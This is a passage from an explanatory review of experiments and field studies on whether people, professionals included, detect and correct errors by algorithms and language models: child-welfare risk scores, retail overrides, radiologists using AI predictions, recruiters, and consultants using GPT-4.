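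The researchers tested the lessons on two tasks, spotting traffic lights in blurred photographs and answering multiple-choice exam questions with GPT-3.5's help.

| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI, no lessons but a rule shown with each case | 81.4% | 69.8% |

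The lessons raised accuracy on the photographs by a statistically significant 5.4 points, to a level above that of either people or the AI alone. Simpler practice, with feedback but no descriptions, led to 80.4% accuracy. That was not significantly better than no practice, but it was not clearly worse than the full lessons either, since the difference of 2.2 points has a standard error of about 1.9. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much the descriptions contributed.

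The lessons made no difference on the exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues attribute this to the large gap in accuracy between people and the AI, and to the AI's convincing explanations. The rules may also have been too vague to use. One rule was to ignore the AI in a region that included algebra, biology, public relations and statistics.

The regions, like the teaching examples, come from cases with known answers, and the method assumes that later cases follow the same distribution. The method can find a weakness that people have overlooked in existing data, but a developer would have to add a lesson about large houses by hand after a few had sold.

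### Debugging exercises and literacy lessons

A more general approach is to teach people to be critical of the AI, in the hope that they will stay critical in new cases. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) designed a debugging exercise to train people to judge each piece of advice instead of relying on a stated accuracy. They tested it with 234 participants, who decided whether hotel reviews were genuine.

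Participants judged 10 reviews with the AI's advice before a debugging exercise and 10 after it. In each batch, the AI's advice was right for eight reviews, and the AI highlighted the words its advice was based on. In the exercise, participants checked eight more reviews, corrected misleading highlights, said whether the advice was right and received feedback. A control group judged the same number of reviews without debugging or feedback.

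The exercise did not help people tell right advice from wrong. Afterwards, participants who first disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 28% of the time, down from 34%, and overall accuracy fell from 67% to 63%. When their first answer was wrong and the advice was right, they accepted the advice 30% of the time, down from 38%. They also became slightly less likely to keep a right answer when the advice was wrong.

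He and colleagues suspect that seeing the AI's weaknesses early gave people a bad first impression. The design made this likely, because the AI was right on only four of the eight debugging reviews. The researchers had wanted to show people equal amounts of good and bad advice. But an AI that is right 80% of the time would do that badly on eight cases only about 6% of the time, so anyone who took the exercise as a fair sample had reason to rely on the AI less. One difficulty for this explanation is that participants across all the groups underestimated the AI even before the exercise, thinking it had been right on about 5.8 of 10 reviews, and gave almost the same estimate afterward.

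Presenting the AI's worst cases first or last made no significant difference, though the groups were small, with about 60 people in each.

Another option is to teach people machine-learning literacy, which Chiang and Yin studied in 2022. A lesson could tell people that models tend to do worse on inputs unlike their training data, which in-range practice doesn't teach. But if the lesson only made people trust all predictions less, it would have the same result as the debugging exercise.

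### When errors on one task affect another

People may also draw on evidence from elsewhere when they lack experience. In the experiment by Erlei and colleagues, participants predicted how much water two fictional crops needed, based on sunshine, temperature and wind. For the easy crop, they had a hint that wind mattered most and temperature didn't matter. For the hard crop, they had to work out the relation themselves. They saw 30 of the AI's predictions for each crop, with the right answers, before choosing which of 10 further predictions to leave to the AI.

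The researchers compared an AI that predicted both crops as well as possible with one that did so for only one crop and made systematic errors on the other. The table gives the share of predictions that participants handed over to the AI for a crop it predicted as well as possible.

| Crop | AI's errors on the other crop | AI good at both crops | AI bad at the other crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Large, about half the time | 46% | 35% |
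| Easy | Moderate, every time | 52% | 41% |
| Hard | Large, about half the time | 78% | 73% |
| Hard | Moderate, every time | 71% | 82% |

Errors on the hard crop made people use the AI less on the easy one, although its predictions for the easy crop were just as good. When the AI instead made errors on the easy crop, the fall from 78% to 73% was not statistically significant, but the rise from 71% to 82% was. That rise surprised the researchers. The AI's predictions for the hard crop may have looked better next to its poor ones for the easy crop, but the experiment did not test this.

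Some spillover between crops is reasonable, since both tasks involve irrigation and a poorly made system might do badly at both. But after 30 predictions for one crop, the AI's record on the other should hardly matter. When the errors on the hard crop were moderate and constant, participants' estimates of the AI's accuracy on the easy crop did not change significantly, yet they handed fewer predictions to it. They seem to have acted on a general impression of the AI that they would not have defended if asked about the easy crop.

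Practice gives people no direct record of how an algorithm performs on inputs outside the practice range, so they can't check their impressions of it there. An estate agent who has never seen the model price a large house can judge it only by its excellent record on flats.

### What people infer from a language model's answers

The agent can ask for the range of floor areas in the training data. Users of a general-purpose language model have no comparable range to check, because the model was trained on an enormous collection of text that they cannot inspect. They have to use its answers to some questions to guess how well it will answer others.

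Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the way people make this guess the human generalization function. It matters because people choose what to use the model for:

performance in use = sum over questions of (share of use that goes to the question × 1 if the model answers it correctly, 0 if not)

A more capable model can therefore perform worse in practice. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can also do multivariable calculus but fails at the simpler single-variable kind. In their example, users give the first model only arithmetic, and it gets everything right. Users of the second model see it solve hard calculus problems, conclude that it can do any mathematics, and give it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, so it gets a third of them wrong.

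To find out how people generalise, the researchers asked participants how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. Participants then saw its answer to a different question and could revise their estimate, but for most randomly chosen pairs of questions they didn't. The researchers therefore used a program to find pairs that were likely to make people revise their estimates, and collected 18,972 responses on questions from 79 tasks.

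The changes were fairly predictable. Given one pair of questions that had changed people's beliefs and one that had not, a small language model trained on the responses identified the pair that had changed them about 81% of the time. It predicted that people would be more likely to revise their estimate after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%). A right answer about a television comedy had little effect on expectations about arithmetic, but a wrong answer about chemistry affected expectations about metabolism.

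These inferences are sensible but can be wrong. After participants saw Llama-2, an open model, correctly work out an economic quantity, they became more confident that it could do a basic sum, which it got wrong. They also became more confident after it correctly tracked football players who had swapped positions, but it then failed on a question with almost the same wording.

### Whether better models mislead people more

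Vafa and colleagues report that when mistakes have serious consequences, larger models can do worse than smaller ones on the questions people choose to give them. They base this on a score for how well people's expectations match a model's answers. If b is the chance people give the model of answering a question correctly, the question adds b to the score when the model is right and α × (1 − b) when it is wrong. A high α means mistakes have serious consequences. They then divide the total by the model's highest possible score.

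GPT-4 had the best score of eight models (0.569) when right and wrong answers counted equally, but the worst (0.379) when α was 99, which corresponds to a user who wants to be 99% sure.

That last result is weaker than it sounds, because the eight scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392. With α at 99, the score is close to people's average doubt about the questions a model gets wrong, so people gave every model's wrong answers a little over a 60% chance of being right. The researchers calculated the scores from 500 sampled pairs of questions, and differences this small could easily be chance.

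The score also doesn't account for how many mistakes a model makes. Suppose GPT-4 is wrong on 20 questions in 100 and a small model on 60, and people accept each answer with a probability equal to their expectation that it is correct. They would accept about 13 wrong answers from GPT-4 and about 37 from the small model. The results suggest that people were no better at anticipating the strongest model's mistakes, but they don't show that this model did more harm.

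### Expecting AI to find hard what people find hard

*Human Learning about AI*, by Dreyfuss and Raux, proposes that people form expectations of an AI as they would of a person, who usually finds the same things hard as everyone else. If so, people should expect an AI to do well on questions that humans find easy, and treat a failure on one of them as a sign of very low ability.

Researchers gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to ChatGPT 3.5. People solved 67% on average and ChatGPT solved 82%, but ChatGPT was no more likely to solve the problems people found easy than the ones they found hard. Other participants predicted either a person's answers or ChatGPT's. Their expectations of ChatGPT fell as problems became harder for people, though only about half as steeply as their expectations of another person. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed an easy problem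 than a hard one, and gained more when it solved a hard problem than an easy one.

A further experiment tested whether feedback would correct this. The researchers sorted problems into two colour-coded sets. The AI was right 66% of the time on both sets, while people were right 78% of the time on the easy set and 23% on the hard set. For 60 problems, participants chose whether a person or the AI would answer and learned whether their choice had been right. They then chose who would answer 10 more problems from each set.

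The best policy, using people for the easy set and the AI for the hard one, yields an average of 14.4 correct answers on the 20 final problems, compared with 13.2 for using the AI on both sets. When the AI had a name and a chatbot's manner, 55% of participants found the best policy and 34% used the AI for everything. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", 73% found the best policy and 15% used the AI for everything.

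Almost half of the participants with the humanlike AI had not found the best policy after 60 rounds, even though the task had only two kinds of problem and each was labeled. Projection may not be the only reason, because participants saw only the results of their own choices. Someone who kept choosing the AI for easy problems never found out how well people did on them. The experiment was also small, with groups of 59 and 58 participants. Still, the difference between the two presentations suggests that a humanlike manner makes it harder to notice an unhumanlike pattern of errors.

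The researchers found similar behaviour among parents and expectant parents who saw real mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. The wrong answers were all equally useless, but some were understandable mistakes and others were bizarre. If a parent asked which car seat to buy, for example, explaining where to install the seat would be an understandable mistake, and recommending baby food would be a bizarre one. After seeing bizarre mistakes, 39% of participants chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% after seeing understandable ones. Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, so a bizarre mistake was not good evidence that the chatbot was bad overall.

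These studies used models from 2022 and 2023, and newer models make far fewer mistakes on questions like these. People's expectations may also have changed, as Vafa and colleagues anticipated, now that many more people have used language models. But greater accuracy leaves people with fewer errors to learn from. If a model is wrong on one question in 100, someone who tries it on 20 has an 82% chance of seeing no mistakes and therefore learning nothing about where it fails.

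## Professionals who can override an algorithm at work

Most participants in the experiments so far earned a few dollars for a task they had first seen that day. A child-welfare worker or a radiologist has years of practice, can usually see facts that the algorithm doesn't use, and may harm someone by following a bad prediction. Any of these differences could make professionals better at catching errors. But hardly any studies of professionals used inputs that were clearly out-of-distribution. In one study the algorithm received wrong data, and in most others the cases were just difficult. The type of input affects what a professional could have noticed.

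### Risk scores computed from wrong data

When someone phones the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a call worker decides whether to send an investigator. In August 2016 the county began showing these workers a risk score from 1 to 20, which reflects how likely a child on the case is to be removed from home or reported again. If the score for removal is 18 or more, the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

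The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so a family with a long record could look like one with hardly any. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores from the correct data and checked whether the workers' decisions had followed the original scores or the recalculated ones. Their data cover 11,802 calls from 2015 to 2017, excluding those the law required the county to investigate.

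These inputs were within the training distribution. A record with few entries is ordinary, so checking it against the training range would probably not have revealed the error. Similarly, if someone entered a house of 160 square metres as 60, the house-price model would predict 230 instead of 530. The value 60 is well inside the model's training range, but an agent standing in the house would see the mistake at once.

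The call workers were in a similar position to that agent. They had heard the call, and they could open the county's records, where the family's history was correct. They had also learned the job before the score existed.

The workers used the score. The overall share of calls they sent for investigation stayed at about 45%, but it rose from 58% to 71% among calls whose correct score required a supervisor's approval to close. They also followed wrong scores less often than correct ones. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the families whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. They investigated 66% of the calls that the screen marked as needing approval to close, but 57% of those marked by mistake. Below the highest scores, there was no similarly clear sign that they corrected scores that were too high.

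The extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile. Among investigated families with displayed scores between 11 and 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low and for 15% of the rest.

### Did the workers notice the fault?

A worker could produce much of this pattern without suspecting that any particular score is wrong. For example, a worker might read the records, estimate the risk on the same 20-point scale and average that estimate with the score on the screen. If the worker's estimates are correct, a family that should score 18 but is displayed as 12 ends up at 15, while a family correctly displayed as 12 stays at 12. The worker is then more likely to investigate the first family, although half of the error remains.

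One result suggests that the workers did better than averaging. Among calls that required approval to close under their correct score, they investigated about the same share whatever score the screen showed, even when it was more than 12 points too low. Averaging would have made them investigate fewer of the families whose displayed score was too low.

But if the displayed score made no difference for these families, seeing high scores can't explain why workers investigated more of them than before. Workers may have learned from using the tool which parts of a record mattered, or the families affected by the fault may have differed in other ways. The errors weren't randomly assigned, so we can't tell from the data which explanation, if either, is right.

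The recalculated scores are also imperfect because they are based on the records as they stood later. The person named as the perpetrator, for example, may have changed in the meantime. If an investigation led to such a change, the "correct" score partly reflects the decision it is supposed to test. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes affected the scores less than the fault did.

The tool showed only a number, not the inputs used to calculate it. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that workers who saw the inputs might have noticed the false zeros, but might also have decided that they didn't need to open the records. The second possibility resembles the result of the experiment on apartment prices, in which people who saw the model's formula corrected its strangest prediction less than people who didn't.

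The study is good evidence that experienced people with access to the right data can compensate for a miscalculated score. It is weaker evidence that they could do so for a family unlike any in the county's files, because neither the model nor the worker would have similar past cases to learn from.

### Merchants who keep products on the shelf

Retailers have reason to let managers override algorithms because algorithms sometimes make errors that anyone who looked would correct. *Believing in Analytics*, by Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, mentions pricing programs that once offered a textbook for $23 million and thousands of products for a penny each. Most overrides, however, concern products for which the right decision is much less obvious.

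Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, tested overrides at a retailer of replacement car parts. A data-driven tool recommended removing certain parts from certain stores, and merchants could keep them. For each part, the retailer followed the tool's recommendation in a random 15% of the stores and the merchants' decisions in the rest. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, although they raised profits for parts in the growth stage of their life cycle and lowered them only for mature and declining parts.

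Growth-stage parts are closer to unfamiliar inputs than anything in the child-welfare study. The retailer has few past sales of a new part to base a forecast on, and none from later in the part's life. If the tool's forecasts are poor for that reason, merchants have more errors to correct. Merchants may also have information that the tool lacks, such as how many cars of a recent model will soon be old enough to need repairs.

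But a merchant who simply likes to keep products would get the same results. Suppose a tool forecasts each part's sales as the average of the last three years and recommends removing any part with a forecast below 5.

| | Sales in the last three years | Forecast | Sales next year | Effect of keeping the part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing part | 2, 4, 8 | 4.7 | 12 | Gain |
| Declining part | 8, 4, 2 | 4.7 | 1 | Loss |

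If the tool recommends removing two parts, one with growing sales and one with declining sales, a merchant who keeps both looks skilled with the first and unskilled with the second, without having distinguished between them. The merchant is like the agent who adds 11 to the price of every home. In the experiment, overriding always meant keeping a part, so general optimism would have helped only where sales were about to rise.

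Both parts in the example have three years of data, so a tool can fail on a growing part because its sales are rising, not because its sales record is short. If scarce data were the main cause, the merchants' advantage should shrink as a growing part's record gets longer. If optimism were the main cause, merchants would keep about the same share of flagged parts at every stage. The overall results fit either explanation.

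The retailer could gain by accepting overrides only for growth-stage parts. The average gain from an override on a growth-stage part was roughly three times the average loss from one on a mature or declining part. The total effect of overrides was negative because growth-stage parts were a small minority.

### Blocking the worst price changes

Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, tested a way to be selective about overrides. An algorithm sets its discounts each week, and category managers can choose a larger discount for a product. In the period studied in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024), managers' changes affected about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue.

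The managers know about fashion trends that have not yet appeared in the sales data, which are sparse for most products. But they choose one discount for all countries, while the algorithm can set a different one for each. And because they can only lower prices, their errors all go in the same direction, as the car-parts merchants' errors do.

The first experiment covered 32,000 products in 12 countries. The researchers blocked managers' price changes that were likely to do badly, based on the predicted difference in profit margin between the manager's price and the algorithm's. This raised profits. The second experiment covered 650,000 products in eight countries and blocked price changes regardless of how well they were predicted to do. This lowered revenue and had no significant effect on profits. The changes that the researchers expected to do well did raise profits.

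On average, the managers' overrides did not clearly help or harm profits, because good and bad ones offset each other. The first experiment alone would have made the managers look worse than they were, since it included only changes that someone had already predicted would fail.

Zalando could tell many of the good overrides from the bad ones in advance, even though the managers apparently could not. But the filter that separates them also relies on a prediction, so if a new trend makes the demand forecast wrong, the filter may block a manager's justified discount. Huelden and colleagues do not report separate results for products unlike those in the algorithm's training data. Zalando limits the size of the algorithm's weekly price changes, partly to reduce the risk from extrapolation.

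### Radiologists with and without a patient's history

Sales figures don't show what a manager knew or how they used it. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients of Stanford's healthcare system, and controlled what information they saw. The radiologists saw each X-ray alone, with an AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI used.

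Some radiologists assessed different patients in each condition. Others assessed the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between sessions so that they would forget their earlier assessments. A third group assessed 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. The last two designs let the researchers compare a radiologist's judgement of the same patient with and without the AI.

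The X-rays were ordinary cases for this AI, and some were difficult. The researchers scored answers against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because no definitive test exists for most of these conditions.

The AI agreed with the specialists more closely than 78% of the radiologists did. It had a 0.85 chance of giving a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than one without it, which is a common measure of performance. An ideal combination of its predictions with the radiologists' own would have raised this to 0.88.

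The patient's history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%. The AI's predictions produced no significant improvement, although radiologists moved their estimates toward the predictions. The history did not detectably change the AI's effect, so there was no sign that it helped radiologists catch the AI's mistakes. Part of the history's benefit may come from the scoring, since the five specialists had seen the history too.

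Low stakes probably do not explain these results. The participants were about as accurate as the radiologists who had originally diagnosed the same patients in hospital. Some participants could also earn a bonus for accuracy, but this made no significant difference.

### Counting the same shadow twice

The average effect was zero, but radiologists became more accurate when the AI predicted with high confidence that a patient did not have a condition, and less accurate when its prediction was uncertain. A radiologist who used the predictions correctly could ignore an uninformative one, so on average the extra information should never make them less accurate.

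Agarwal and colleagues compared several models of how radiologists combined the evidence. The best was

log-odds of final estimate = 0.88 × log-odds of own estimate + 0.26 × AI's evidence

AI's evidence = log-odds of AI's prediction − log-odds of how common the condition is

The second line assumes that the AI's predictions are calibrated. The weight of 0.26 means radiologists gave the AI much less weight than their own reading. Their other mistake was a form of correlation neglect. They treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray.

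Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist sees a faint shadow and estimates a 30% chance of it. The AI also gives 30%, because of the same shadow. If its prediction adds nothing new, the radiologist should stay at 30%, but the estimate given by the equation rises to about 40%. If the AI gives 2% instead, the estimate falls to about 23%, which is the right direction but probably too small a change.

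Counting the same shadow twice, once in the radiologist's own reading of the image and once in the AI's prediction, can explain why the AI's uncertain predictions did harm. Giving the AI too little weight cannot explain the harm by itself, because a radiologist who made only that mistake would still benefit from the predictions, just less than they could. If radiologists are double counting, telling them to trust the AI more could backfire, because they would give more weight to evidence they had already counted.

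The danger is probably greater for unfamiliar images, such as one showing an unusual implant that both the radiologist and the AI could mistake for disease, but the experiment did not test such cases.

The radiologists' training included 50 example X-rays with the AI's output and a summary of the AI's accuracy, which gave them little chance to learn when the AI is wrong.

In an interview with Krass (2025) for *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, Moehring contrasted the radiologists with the fact-checkers he and Agarwal had also studied, who mainly overestimated their own information. The radiologists judged their own evidence about right, which Moehring attributed to long practice with X-rays. That practice apparently did not help them interpret the AI's evidence, which they neglected. Moehring suggested training AI systems to focus on what people tend to miss, so that the AI's information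 overlaps less with theirs.

Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, given how radiologists currently use AI predictions, a hospital should leave most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its predictions. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more patients would benefit from a radiologist using the AI's predictions.

### Recruiters with better and worse algorithms

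Professionals can also miss an algorithm's errors because they don't look for them. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua argues that a better algorithm gives people less reason to look, so they may make worse decisions with it than with a worse algorithm.

In one model, a person can follow the algorithm or check the case, which takes effort but guarantees the right answer. Suppose checking is worth the effort only if the algorithm has more than a 20% chance of being wrong. A person whose algorithm is right 75% of the time will check every case and get them all right. With an algorithm that is right 85% of the time, the same person will check nothing and get 85% right. Both choices are reasonable for the person, but the employer gets better decisions with the less accurate algorithm.

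Dell'Acqua tested this with 181 professional recruiters, who each judged 44 job applications. He built the applications from an international survey that measured people's mathematical skills, and the recruiters had to select candidates whose skills were above a certain level. They judged four applications alone and eight with their algorithm, with feedback on each, and then 32 without feedback. They knew roughly how accurate their algorithm was. The table gives his estimates for the last 32 applications, leaving out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

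| | No algorithm | 75% accurate | 85% accurate | Almost perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Score including confidence (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Advice followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |

The claim that the worse algorithm led to better decisions depends on the second row, the score that includes confidence. The difference in that score was borderline significant (p = 0.06, or 0.05 with more controls). The share of right decisions differed by one percentage point between the two imperfect algorithms, which could easily be chance (p = 0.52).

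Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, makes this objection and doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. The score can change even if the decisions don't. A right decision earns between 6 points (no confidence) and 10 (extreme confidence), and a wrong one earns between 5 (no confidence) and 1 (extreme confidence). A recruiter who is right 75% of the time scores 5.75 with no confidence and 7.75 with extreme confidence, so a difference of 0.2 between groups does not necessarily mean that one group made better decisions. Dell'Acqua preregistered both measures.

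Collins also points out that recruiters with the better algorithm were right 74% of the time but could have been right 85% of the time by following it. On this view, they relied on the algorithm too little. The model assumes that effort leads to the right answer, but recruiters working alone were less accurate than even the worse algorithm. Making them more attentive could help only if they knew which applications to examine.

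The effect on time is stronger evidence. Recruiters with the worse algorithm spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the better one. Recruiters with the better algorithms spent about as long as those who had none, so the difference arose because the worse algorithm slowed people down. The study's other measure of effort, the number of times recruiters clicked to reveal more of an application, did not differ significantly.

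Rough calculations from regression estimates suggest that 53%, the share of advice followed by recruiters with the worse algorithm, is too low or measures something other than simple agreement. Together with their accuracy, it implies that these recruiters accepted about 69% of the algorithm's right advice and only 5% of its wrong advice. The same calculation for the better algorithm gives 78% and 48%. Rejecting 95% of an algorithm's wrong advice would be extraordinary for people who were right 72% of the time when working alone.

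Even if the effect on time is real, its cause is unclear. The instructions said that the better algorithm had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the worse one had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". Collins suspects that these phrases mattered more than the difference between 85% and 75%. If so, a company could keep people alert by describing a good algorithm more cautiously, without making it worse.

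The applications were difficult but not out-of-distribution, since software engineers had developed the imperfect algorithms on data from the same survey. According to the instructions, the algorithms' mistakes were also on close calls. A recruiter could therefore focus on borderline candidates, but this would be the wrong strategy for an unfamiliar input on which the algorithm looked certain.

### Whether experience helps

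Dell'Acqua reports that the worse algorithm mainly helped experienced recruiters, raising their accuracy by 3.1 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for less experienced recruiters. The almost perfect algorithm raised accuracy by 10.9 points for experienced recruiters and 16.8 for less experienced ones, because experienced recruiters were more inclined to overrule it. This would make sense if experience makes people rely more on their own judgment, which helps when the algorithm is poor and hurts when it is good. But the groups were small, and both differences could be due to chance.

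Among the radiologists, 48% became more accurate with the AI. Agarwal and colleagues cite a later analysis of their data in which neither experience nor accuracy without the AI reliably predicted who benefited. In another analysis, radiologists who judged their own accuracy more realistically improved more.

### Consultants and a convincing wrong answer

The call workers saw only a number, but a language model also gives reasons. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested 758 management consultants from the Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use GPT-4. On tasks that suited the model, its users worked faster and produced better answers. The researchers also designed one business problem that GPT-4 was likely to get wrong. Consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, and the spreadsheet figures were misleading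 to anyone who didn't also read the interview notes carefully.

Consultants without AI solved this problem about 84% of the time, and those with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to solve it. Consultants who had received a short introduction to using the model did worse than the other GPT-4 users.

GPT-4 could not reliably solve the problem, but nobody outside OpenAI could say whether the problem was unlike its training data. The distinction hardly mattered for the consultants, because they had all the evidence they needed, and most of their colleagues used that evidence to solve the problem. Like the call workers, they could have found the error by checking the original material, but many accepted a well-argued answer instead. Current models would probably solve this problem.
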